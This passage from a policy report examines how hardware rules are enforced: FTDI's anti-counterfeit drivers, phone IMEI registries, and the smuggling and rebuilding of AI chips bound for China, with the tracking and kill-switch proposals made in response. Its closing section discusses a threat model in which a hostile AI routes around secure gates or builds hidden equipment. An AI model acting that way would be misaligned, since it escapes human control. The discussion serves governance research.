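If 20,000 of the 100,000 "fakes" in the example were lawful substitutes, the test would disable 19,800 of them. These and the 9,900 genuine devices would make up 27% of the devices it disabled. A test for a missing proof check would avoid this particular confusion, because a mandate would forbid any controller without the check, regardless of who made it.

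### Destroying, refusing and warning

The mildest response to a suspected imitation is only to tell its owner. FTDI's two drivers went further, each in a different way.

| Response | Effect on the owner | Remedy after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the device's memory | It fails on every computer | Somebody has to find the cause and reprogram it |
| Refuse to work with it | It fails on computers with the new driver | Install an older or corrected driver |
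| Insert text into its data | Attached equipment receives text it did not expect | Install an older or corrected driver |
| Warn the owner | None, until the owner decides to act | Ignore the warning, or ask the maker to check |

Whether a driver rewrites an imitation chip, won't work with it, or only warns the user matters most when the device is part of a larger system. Suppose a hospital laptop collects readings from a patient monitor through a cable with an imitation FT232. If a driver update rewrites the chip, the readings stop, and a spare laptop won't restore them because the fault is now in the cable. If the new driver just won't work with the chip, a spare laptop with the old driver restores the readings within minutes, provided somebody thinks to try it. A warning would let the hospital replace the cable at a convenient time, and would be the right choice unless the imitation were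 itself dangerous.

In a factory, inserted text could be worse than a connection that carries no data. A well-designed oven controlled by a computer over a serial line discards commands it doesn't recognize, but a badly designed one might stop or misread them. Hackaday raised such risks for medical and industrial equipment in general, without describing an actual accident. One of its readers described a friend's vinyl-cutting machine that stopped working. After a long search, the friend found the fake chip, failed to revive it and replaced it with a genuine one.

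FTDI had no way of knowing what equipment was connected when its driver ran. A reader quoted the datasheet of a related FTDI chip, which excludes medical devices whose failure might injure somebody. FTDI could point out that its chips were not meant for critical uses, but equipment makers could use them that way anyway.

Like FTDI, a regulator that disabled chips remotely would not know what each one was being used for. The safest time to enforce a rule on a drone is before takeoff, because disabling its controller in the air could drop it on people below. A GPU might be running a hospital's scheduling system, so its owner would need time to move the work elsewhere before it was disabled.

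FTDI could disable the imitation chips only because they depended on its driver. Imitators could avoid this by copying the way a genuine chip handles memory, which might take only a few lines of code because their chips were programmable. A maker of certified drone controllers could not use this method against a hobby controller, which runs its own software and takes no updates from that maker. Some countries enforce their phone rules without altering the device, by barring unregistered phones from their mobile networks.

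## Refusing service to unregistered devices: phone registries

Some governments order their mobile networks to refuse service to phones that were smuggled, stolen or never approved by a regulator. This makes the networks relying parties and leaves the phones themselves intact. Phone registries are probably the largest trial so far of stopping unwanted devices where people use them, instead of at ports and in shops.

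### How a network recognizes a phone

Every mobile phone carries an International Mobile Equipment Identity (IMEI), a 15-digit number that is separate from the customer's identity on the SIM card. 3GPP's *International Mobile Station Equipment Identity, Software Version Number and Permanent Equipment Identifier*, part of the technical standards for mobile networks, sets out its structure. The first eight digits identify the model, the next six are the phone's own serial number, and the last is a check digit. The maker calculates the check digit by doubling every second digit of the first 14, adding up all the resulting digits and choosing the digit that brings the total to a multiple of ten. This helps catch typing mistakes, but forgers can calculate a valid check digit too.

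The network checks the number when a phone tries to connect.

1. The phone asks to join, and the network requests its IMEI.
2. The network pauses the connection and sends the IMEI to its *equipment identity register*, a database of phones. Oracle's *SS7/Sigtran EIR Call Flow*, a manual for one such product, notes that the message may also include the customer's identity from the SIM card.
3. The register searches for the first 14 digits in up to three lists: a white list of permitted phones, a black list of barred ones and a grey list of phones to watch.
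4. The network admits the phone, admits it and tracks it, or refuses it.

Under 3GPP's *International Mobile station Equipment Identities (IMEI)* (2016), networks may repeat the IMEI check whenever a phone tries to connect, and even during a call. They must still let a refused phone make emergency calls.

A network with only a black list admits any phone that nobody has reported. A white list shuts out every unknown phone, so the state has to collect data about all legitimate users, as Techweez (2025) pointed out. A certified-hardware mandate would need a white list, because nobody reports a look-alike that works well.

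Both lists depend on the phone reporting its real IMEI. The standard requires makers to protect the IMEI against tampering, but the phone doesn't use a device key to prove its identity. If a forger copies an approved phone's IMEI onto another phone, the register returns the same answer for both.

### Turkey

Turkey has run a phone registry for about two decades. Manufacturers and importers register the phones they sell, and people who bring one from abroad have 120 days to register it. They can register one phone per passport every three years. The fee in 2026 is 54,258 lira, or $1,212, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye moves to shut down unregistered dual IMEI devices* (2026). The registry added 3.963 million devices in one quarter, 2.784 million of them smartphones (Daily Sabah's *Nearly 4M devices registered with IMEI in Türkiye’s first quarter*).

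A phone that holds two SIM cards has two IMEIs, one for each line. The Turkish regulator, BTK, says some people exploited this to make several phones look like one registered phone. One way would be to register a phone properly and then enter another phone's IMEI as its second one. BTK requires evidence that both IMEIs belong to the same phone before it records the second, but it accepts screenshots, which are easy to fake.

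BTK began monitoring for mismatched numbers on January 1, 2026. It warned owners by text message and left their phones working for 120 days. Anyone who had not paid the fee by May 1 was to lose voice and data service. Daily Sabah put the number of phones at risk in the thousands, a small fraction of the millions on the register, but that figure includes only the cases BTK noticed.

The registration fee is higher than the price of many phones, so people have a strong reason to avoid it by registering falsely. A regulator that cared only about keeping out unapproved devices could register phones for free.

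### Pakistan

Pakistan's Device Identification, Registration and Blocking System (DIRBS) is meant to keep illegally imported and noncompliant phones off mobile networks. The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority launched it on May 10, 2018, and set January 15, 2019 as the start date for blocking (Masooma 2020, *DIRBS is a bust, but there may be a way out yet*). The system automatically registers compliant phones already on a network (Federal Board of Revenue, *Mobile Devices Regularization*). Buyers can check a phone by texting its IMEI to 8484.

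In *DIRBS Creating Opportunities & Aiding Economic Growth of Pakistan* (2020), the regulator reported that phone imports "via legal channels" rose by 63%, from 17.2 million in 2018 to 28.02 million in 2019. But both totals include phones assembled in Pakistan, according to figures in a later presentation by the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (2023). Imports alone rose by 35%, from 12.07 million to 16.28 million, while local production more than doubled, from 5.20 million to 11.74 million. Legal imports had been higher before the scheme, at 21.36 million in 2016, and did not pass that level until 2020. Blocking may well have helped local factories by removing cheaper smuggled competitors, but the size of the effect is unknown because nobody had counted the smuggled phones beforehand.

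Tax receipts are better evidence. Before DIRBS, the government collected nothing from individuals who brought phones into the country. It collected 4.14 billion rupees from them in the first 13 months, according to a study by the regulator summarized in Business Recorder, and 35 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to the news site ProPakistani. Most of these people had already got their phones past customs, so they probably paid to avoid losing service. Revenue from commercial imports was 22 billion rupees in the year before, and the tax authority expected 56 billion in 2019–20, but changes in tax rates or in the value of the rupee could have produced part of that increase.

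Reports of how many phones Pakistan has blocked are hard to reconcile. Ahmed's *Pakistan* (Gulf News, January 2026) reports that the regulator blocked nearly 100 million devices in the 2024–25 fiscal year, including 868,000 stolen ones. But in July 2025, CW Pakistan's *PTA Blocks Over 55 Million Fake Phones* had reported 826,000 blocked stolen phones, apparently as a total since the registry's launch, so the 100 million is almost certainly a running total too. It also counts blocked identity numbers, so a fake phone can be counted more than once if its owner gives it a new number after it is blocked.

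Pakistan was still fighting unregistered phones more than six years after blocking began. In May 2025 the regulator warned of raids, arrests and confiscations with the federal police, according to Digital Rights Monitor's *Pakistan launches crackdown on unregistered mobile phones amid security and fraud concerns* (2025). In July 2026 it announced an upgrade meant to make registration easier (Aasil Ahmed, *PTA is Upgrading DIRBS for Easier Device Registration*, 2026).

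### India

India relies mainly on a black list. Each network has its own equipment register, and a central register shares the barred numbers among the networks, according to the Government of India's website for the system. Since May 2023, people across the country have been able to get a lost or stolen phone blocked.

By late 2025 the networks had blocked more than 4.2 million lost or stolen phones, according to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. The authorities had traced 2.6 million and returned 723,000, about 17% of those blocked. They can trace a stolen phone when someone puts a new SIM card in it, because the phone then sends the network both its IMEI and the new user's number. The government had also blocked 620,000 IMEIs that it linked to fraud.

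New phones go through a separate system, Device Setu, in which manufacturers, brand owners and importers register IMEIs and obtain certificates for free (Press Information Bureau (2025)), so an honest importer has little reason to forge a number. These figures are evidence that a black list helps theft victims, but they do not measure how many uncertified phones are in use.

### Kenya

Kenya tried to introduce a white list of phones but lost in court. In October 2024 the Communications Authority told networks to connect only phones that a tax database listed as compliant, starting on January 1, 2025. The Kenya Revenue Authority would get the phones' identification numbers from importers and assemblers, and travelers would declare the phones they meant to use in the country. The revenue authority exempted visitors who kept their foreign SIM cards.

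Kenya's High Court quashed both agencies' notices on July 18, 2025, in *Katiba Institute v Communications Authority of Kenya & 2 others*. It held that an IMEI becomes personal data once the phone is in use, since the network can connect it to the owner's phone number, calls and location. The agencies had not cited an adequate law or published rules on what would happen to the data, and the court feared that the state could monitor people's routine activities. It barred every state agency from acting on the notices. The judgment does not rule out a registry, because the constitution allows a law to limit privacy if the limit is reasonable and justified. A regulator that wanted a white list of drones would be safer with an act of parliament specifying who could see the records and for how long.

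The government has since tried other methods, and in February 2026 the Communications Authority banned the sale and use of 21 phone brands it had not approved. TechCabal's *Is your phone banned in Kenya?* (2026) describes the ban as part of an effort that included linking IMEI records to the tax system in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the court's order.

The Finance Bill 2026 would then have replaced the 10% excise duty on phones with a 25% duty, due when a phone was first activated on a Kenyan network. Parliament dropped the plan. Ndiritu Muriithi, who chairs the tax authority's board, still defends it because importers hide expensive phones in shared cargo and under-declare them. But the bill never defined activation, and a phone used only on Wi-Fi might never have triggered the tax, according to *Why KRA Proposed a 25% Tax on Phones When They First Connect* (Ngugi, 2026).

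### Copied numbers and borrowed passports

Pakistan's regulator checks IMEIs against an international database of valid numbers, so invented numbers are likely to fail and forgers have reason to copy real ones. As of 2020 it had blocked 24.3 million fake IMEIs and 657,645 copied ones. By January 2026 the totals were 72 million fake and 27 million copied, and the copied share had risen from under 3% to about 27%. Forgers may have switched to copying as the registry improved. Some of the increase could also come from counting phones instead of IMEIs, since ProPakistani reported 880,780 copied IMEIs in use with 5.28 million phone numbers, an average of six each.

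Network operators are well placed to detect copied serial numbers, because phones connect far more often than drones would visit a docking station. But blocking a copied number also cuts off the owner of the genuine phone.

Personal allowances create a different weakness. A dealer in Turkey could pay travelers who don't need their one registration to let him use their passports. Every document would be genuine, like the tachograph cards that truck drivers borrowed, so a registry official would see only a traveler registering a phone. The dealer could also bribe the official. Making a phone's identity harder to fake, even with attestation, would stop neither method, because both work by getting the phone's number onto the list improperly.

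### Owners who lose service

Blocking an unregistered phone penalizes whoever holds it when the network checks it, and that is often not the smuggler. In August 2026 Pakistan's regulator was still telling people to check a phone's IMEI before buying, to avoid one that the networks would later block (ARY News' *PTA introduces system to identify unregistered mobile phones* (2026)). Someone who buys a cheap second-hand phone from a stranger may not know about the check, and probably can't get the money back. Blocking is hardest on people who can't afford an approved phone. The organization that challenged Kenya's notices argued that such rules could disproportionately harm marginalized groups, according to allAfrica.

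Phone registries also caused trouble for travelers and students. In Pakistan, after repeated complaints about blocked phones from foreign visitors and Pakistanis living abroad, the Federal Board of Revenue and the telecoms regulator let each of them temporarily register one phone. A repair abroad can cause the same problem in Turkey, because a replacement may have a new IMEI (Apple's *If you get an alert from BTK in Türkiye*). Turkey now lets the repair companies apply to transfer the registration, which owners previously had to do themselves.

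Carriers can also block phones by mistake. After Australia closed its 3G networks, carriers blocked phones they had not approved, and owners could not get them unblocked even with proof that they were compatible, according to Wikipedia's *International Mobile Equipment Identity*.

Oracle's *EIR List Determination* describes an existing network equipment setting that admits a barred phone if it is used with a listed customer's SIM card. A regulator could use this setting to offer a gentler amnesty, letting people who bought in good faith keep their phones. Because the phone would not work for anyone else, it would lose most of its resale value, and dealers would gain little by stocking more barred phones.

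### What the device has to need

Refusing service works only if a device needs the service, every supplier of that service checks devices and refuses those that fail, and the device needs the service again after its owner has had a chance to alter it. Together, these requirements are called the *dependence condition*.

Phones meet this condition unusually well. A country has a handful of mobile networks, each of which needs a government license to use the airwaves, so a government can compel all of them. A phone also has to reconnect constantly. But the condition holds only for part of what a phone does. Koç University in Turkey tells its foreign students that an unregistered phone loses calling but keeps its other features. The owner can still take photographs and use Wi-Fi, much as a banned console can still play games offline.

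A delivery drone that reports its position over the mobile network also meets the condition, because its operator can't run the service without a connection. A drone that somebody flies from a field doesn't, because it communicates directly with the owner's handheld transmitter on unlicensed frequencies and finds its position from satellites that broadcast to everybody. The same airframe could belong in either group, depending on how its owner uses it.

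Refusing service to unregistered workshop tools is even harder. A computer-controlled milling machine cuts metal parts from a design file, which the owner can load from a memory stick. The machine needs electricity, but the power company can't tell what is plugged in.

| What the device or its owner needs | Who would have to refuse | How the owner could avoid the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile connection | A few licensed networks | Use Wi-Fi, a direct radio link or no connection |
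| Batteries, cutting bits, metal | Every shop and manufacturer | Buy a standard part elsewhere |
| Insurance | Insurers | Go without |
| Maintenance | Repairers, or only the maker | Repair it with standard parts |

A lock on supplies usually restricts the wrong machine. If a certified drone accepts only certified batteries, an uncertified drone can still use those batteries. To prevent this, the battery would have to withhold power from uncertified drones. Many batteries contain electronics that could require an attestation before delivering power, but the cells inside are ordinary goods, and anyone can wire them into a pack without that check. Supplies such as cutting bits and blocks of steel can't perform a check at all.

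A drone will take off whether or not anyone has insured it. Owners need insurance mostly when they are businesses whose customers, lenders or landlords ask to see a policy. Even if the law required insurance for every flight, as India's draft drone bill would, an owner who ignored the rule about controllers could ignore that one too, and officials would have to catch him the same way. An insurer that checks the drone once a year also can't tell whether the owner changed the controller the next day.

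Maintenance gives a regulator more control when the machine is complicated. If only the maker's technicians have the software and parts to keep an industrial machine running, the maker can inspect it at each visit and refuse to repair it if somebody has altered it. This would not affect machines from a rival maker with its own technicians, unless the law bound them too. A hobby drone can go without professional repair, because its owner can replace a broken motor or controller with another standard part in an evening.

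## Smuggled, repaired and rebuilt AI chips

Tegmark and Omohundro would add proof checks to AI chips (accelerators) soon after adding them to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories. An owner can run these chips in a private building without a mobile network or a visit from the maker, so the chips meet the dependence condition much less well than phones do.

No law yet requires a proof check in an AI chip. But since October 2022 American companies have needed a license to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department tightened the rule a year later. It covers Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, and the B200, from the newer Blackwell generation. Smugglers have built a gray market in these chips, and nearly everything they sell is genuine.

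### How many chips reached China

The research group Epoch AI measures computing power in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100 chips that would match it. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

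Epoch AI combined two estimates. One starts from diversion, the point where chips leave lawful channels. Epoch AI listed the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted them because many allegations are unproven and some chips may never have arrived, then divided by the share of smuggling it thought investigators had discovered. It put that share at about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%, although a note to the same report gives 60% as the upper end.

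The estimate depends mostly on a guess about what share of smuggling investigators have found. Suppose the known cases come to 130,000 H100-equivalents after the discounts. If investigators have found a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 520,000, close to Epoch AI's median of 530,000 for this method. If they have found a tenth, it is 1.3 million, and if they have found 80%, it is about 160,000.

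Two cases make up almost 90% of the list. One concerns servers from a company widely believed to be Super Micro Computer, in California. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia's staff found only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, but nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China.

The other estimate starts from resale inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold. For 2024, it assumed roughly 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It based the dealer range on newspaper reporters' finding of between 70 and 100. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range that reaches 2.3 million.

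Epoch AI averaged the two estimates and notes that averaging narrows the range and raises the median. The narrower range would be fully justified only if the two methods' errors were independent. Both methods rely heavily on journalists, so if reporters tend to miss the same kind of smuggling, both estimates are too low.

Online listings suggest a similar scale. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The stated quantities implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers can advertise chips they do not have, or chips that another dealer is also advertising.

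According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Importers in China have little reason to hide a lawful purchase, but exporters in Malaysia may have a strong reason to hide the sale. Countries also classify and value goods differently, so smuggling may not explain the whole gap.

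Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power, roughly what xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time. The smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, and training a frontier model requires thousands of them in one place, so the comparison shows only what a 3% leak could support if one buyer collected all of it.

### Prosecutions in 2026

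The largest case shows how smugglers can deceive an inspector on site. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion of servers. They did not charge the company. According to the indictment, Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, helped set up "dummy" servers in December 2025 for a Commerce Department officer to inspect, after the real ones had gone to China. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, according to the Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

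In October, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) traces one order described in the indictment.

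1. Lui ordered 27 servers with H100 chips from an American manufacturer for about $7.6 million.
2. He gave manufacturers documents naming users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where no license was necessary.
3. A packing list recorded the shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur.
4. Soon afterwards, an alleged accomplice emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China.

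The manufacturer could have checked every document and found nothing wrong until the last step. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes a smaller case from March, in which three people allegedly ordered 750 servers, worth about $170 million, and falsely certified where the servers were going. Taiwan indicted nine people in September over exports of Nvidia's B300 (Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*).

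Nvidia's own checks have also met resistance. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, blamed smuggling on "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia tried to inspect its shipments to Megaspeed, but Megaspeed blocked some of the inspections. Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list, although Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List of restricted companies on November 23, 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

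### Renting instead of buying

American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to use restricted chips without importing them, by renting them in data centers abroad, until the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on November 16, 2026 to limit the practice. Some chips also pass through several intermediaries before anyone uses them. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into American companies with Chinese owners, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

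A rented chip stays in the right building with the right owner, so a location check finds nothing wrong. A proof check would work better, because the chip would check the renter's program like any other.

### Repair shops and new boards

AI chips often run day and night, and they wear out. Nvidia does not service smuggled ones, so independent workshops do. In July 2025, repairers in Shenzhen told reporters that about a dozen small companies there fixed banned Nvidia processors. One company said it handled up to 500 a month and had a test room that could hold 256 servers. The work included replacing fans and repairing memory and circuit boards.

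Under a mandate, every repair to a chip older than the rule would keep a processor without a proof check in use for longer.

Other workshops turn a card into a different product. The RTX 4090 is an Nvidia gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and US rules of October 2023 restricted its sale to China. By early 2025, Chinese workshops were moving its processor to a new circuit board with 48 gigabytes, which lets one card hold a larger AI model. The processor is genuine, but Nvidia neither designed nor approved the new board.

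If a regulator certified an AI chip as a complete unit, with its processor, board, memory, software and seal, then smuggling, repairing and rebuilding it would each leave a different part of the certificate accurate.

| What happens to the unit | What stays as certified | What the regulator can no longer rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers ship it in its box | The whole unit | Its location and owner |
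| The owner rents it out | The whole unit, its location and its owner | Who is using it |
| The owner sells it second-hand | The processor and its device key | The registered owner, and perhaps the software |
| A workshop repairs it | Usually the processor | The replaced parts and the seal |
| A workshop moves the processor to a new board | The processor | The board, the memory and any check that was on the old board |

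The last row supports putting the check on the same silicon as the arithmetic, so that it goes wherever the processor goes. Tamper detection that erased the device key would make an unauthorized rebuild much less useful, but a legitimate repair might trigger it too. The regulator would then have to license repairers to restore keys, and supervise them better than European authorities supervised the workshops that serviced tachographs.

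### Location verification

The *Chip Security Act* would require exporters of AI chips to track them. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a group of representatives introduced a companion bill in the House (Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). The August 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee (2025) gave the Commerce Department a year to require that a chip have a mechanism for verifying its location before anyone exports it or transfers it within a foreign country.

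The usual way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a server. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a signed answer comes back after one millisecond, the round trip was at most 200 kilometers and the chip is within 100 kilometers of the server. Distance and slow equipment can only add to the delay. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles and says a software update is enough to add the feature. Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary.

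Kuala Lumpur is more than 2,000 kilometers from mainland China, so even a crude location measurement would have distinguished Lui's declared destination from the alleged real one. The dummy servers would also have failed because they had no device keys to answer with.

The method assumes that the device key is still inside the chip and that the chip is switched on and connected. Huang told the Senate that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before setup, so a regulator cannot treat a missing response during that time as evidence of theft. Location verification also does not by itself stop a smuggled chip from working. Somebody has to investigate, and Transformer describes the Commerce Department's export-control bureau as extremely short of resources.

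Nvidia and its critics have disagreed about whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the SIA, the chip makers' association, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him the opposite privately, but never in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account.

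Fleet Intelligence, software that Nvidia announced in 2025, lets a data center monitor its processors. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that it became generally available for free in May 2026. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialize in AI to use the software, so that American auditors could verify which chips they had and where. It also said its staff would visit sites after delivery (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*).

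The software covers more than 100,000 processors, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported. Nvidia has not disclosed a penalty for customers who do not comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. On December 3, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed that bill. The version Eastland describes would accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The 2025 draft excluded consumer hardware, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. If that exclusion remains, the act probably won't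 cover gaming cards like those the workshops rebuild.

### Chips that need permission to work

Foster told Reuters in 2025 that he also wanted to prevent chips from starting up unless they had the proper export license. The Chip Security Act leaves out this part of his original plan, the one that most resembled a proof check. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch.

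Researchers call such features *hardware-enabled guarantees*. In 2024 James Petrie proposed a version for existing chips that resembles the token-fed GPU Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested. A chip would disable itself unless it held a current license from a regulator, so a smuggled chip would stop working when its license ran out, wherever it was.

Petrie's design assumes that the chip accepts only software signed by its maker, blocks a return to older versions, and has secure permanent memory. Public documents suggested that the H100 had all three. He acknowledged that without new hardware the design remained open to physical attack, though he thought attacks might be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The Shenzhen repairers are some evidence against relying heavily on those obstacles. Fixing a memory fault is far easier than extracting a key, but their business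 shows that skilled people can work undisturbed on hundreds of banned processors a month.

A more ambitious design from 2025, called *flexHEG*, adds a "guarantee processor" that watches the data entering and leaving the AI chip and can block workloads that break a rule. A sealed enclosure protects both from tampering. Its designers, who included Petrie and Dalrymple, wanted it to be open source so that rival governments could examine it. They called it technically challenging but thought engineers could develop it by 2027. Nvidia's late-2026 measures concern where chips are and who has them, and do not include approving workloads.

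The designers' main unsolved problem is the enclosure, because the rest of the design depends on the owner being unable to access the guarantee processor. The enclosure would have to survive shipping, maintenance and resale, and still detect tampering by a patient opponent. An update could add Petrie's design to older chips, but the owner of a smuggled H100 has no reason to install it.

### The reaction in China

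Chinese officials have treated talk of on-chip controls as a threat. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. The agency pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no back doors. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Will Now Let Data Center Customers Track Their Entire AI GPU* reports that the company has also denied that its location software includes a kill switch.

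The United States had allowed H20 sales again that month, but China then restricted imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI. Lawfare writes that China has both approved and throttled imports of the disputed chips. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues.

Suspicion of hidden controls is only one possible reason. China also wants its own chip makers to grow, and a security warning about an American product helps them. Either way, a buyer who distrusts a certified chip may prefer a Chinese one, and a Chinese chip without the check would be an openly sold substitute that no American factory rule could reach.

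### Does unprotected hardware defeat the proposal?

In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro concedes that a device is much harder to secure when an adversary possesses it, and that people with untracked processors can run whatever AI models they like. But he argues that harm generally comes from what a model does in the world, not from running it. Society could therefore put secure gates around equipment that carries out actions, such as drones, robots and laboratory machines, and around services such as email and cloud computing. An untrusted AI on a smuggled chip could still propose an action, but a secure gate elsewhere would determine whether it was carried out.

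This reduces what the mandate has to cover. It is a strong reply for a DNA synthesizer, because the smuggled chip cannot make a virus without a machine that accepts its instructions. Critics answer that some machines will never have a gate, and that a hostile AI or its user will look for those. An AI could also build its own equipment in a hidden place. Omohundro has agreed elsewhere that hidden AI is potentially a huge problem. He has suggested networks of sensors that provably report only specified events. These might let governments agree to watch for hidden machines without spying on everything else, though he said he did not yet understand how this would work.

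The disagreement depends on how many dangerous actions remain possible through ungated equipment. Smuggling figures for AI chips are not enough to settle that, and they are not evidence about whether anyone can write a correct specification of safe behavior. They are more relevant to the separate proposal to gate the processors themselves.

Smuggled AI chips support the case for certified hardware in one respect. Almost all of them are genuine products of a few companies, so a check built into the silicon would have traveled to China with them. A buyer in Shenzhen who wants Nvidia's performance still has to find an Nvidia chip, whereas a drone owner can replace a certified controller with a hobby one that does the same job.

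The smuggling cases weaken the assumption that large owners will let inspectors in and show them the real machines. Megaspeed blocked inspections, and Sun has pleaded guilty in a case that included staged servers. The cases also weaken any plan that depends on old chips going out of use quickly, because hundreds of thousands of smuggled processors were made without a proof check, and a new rule for factories would not change them.
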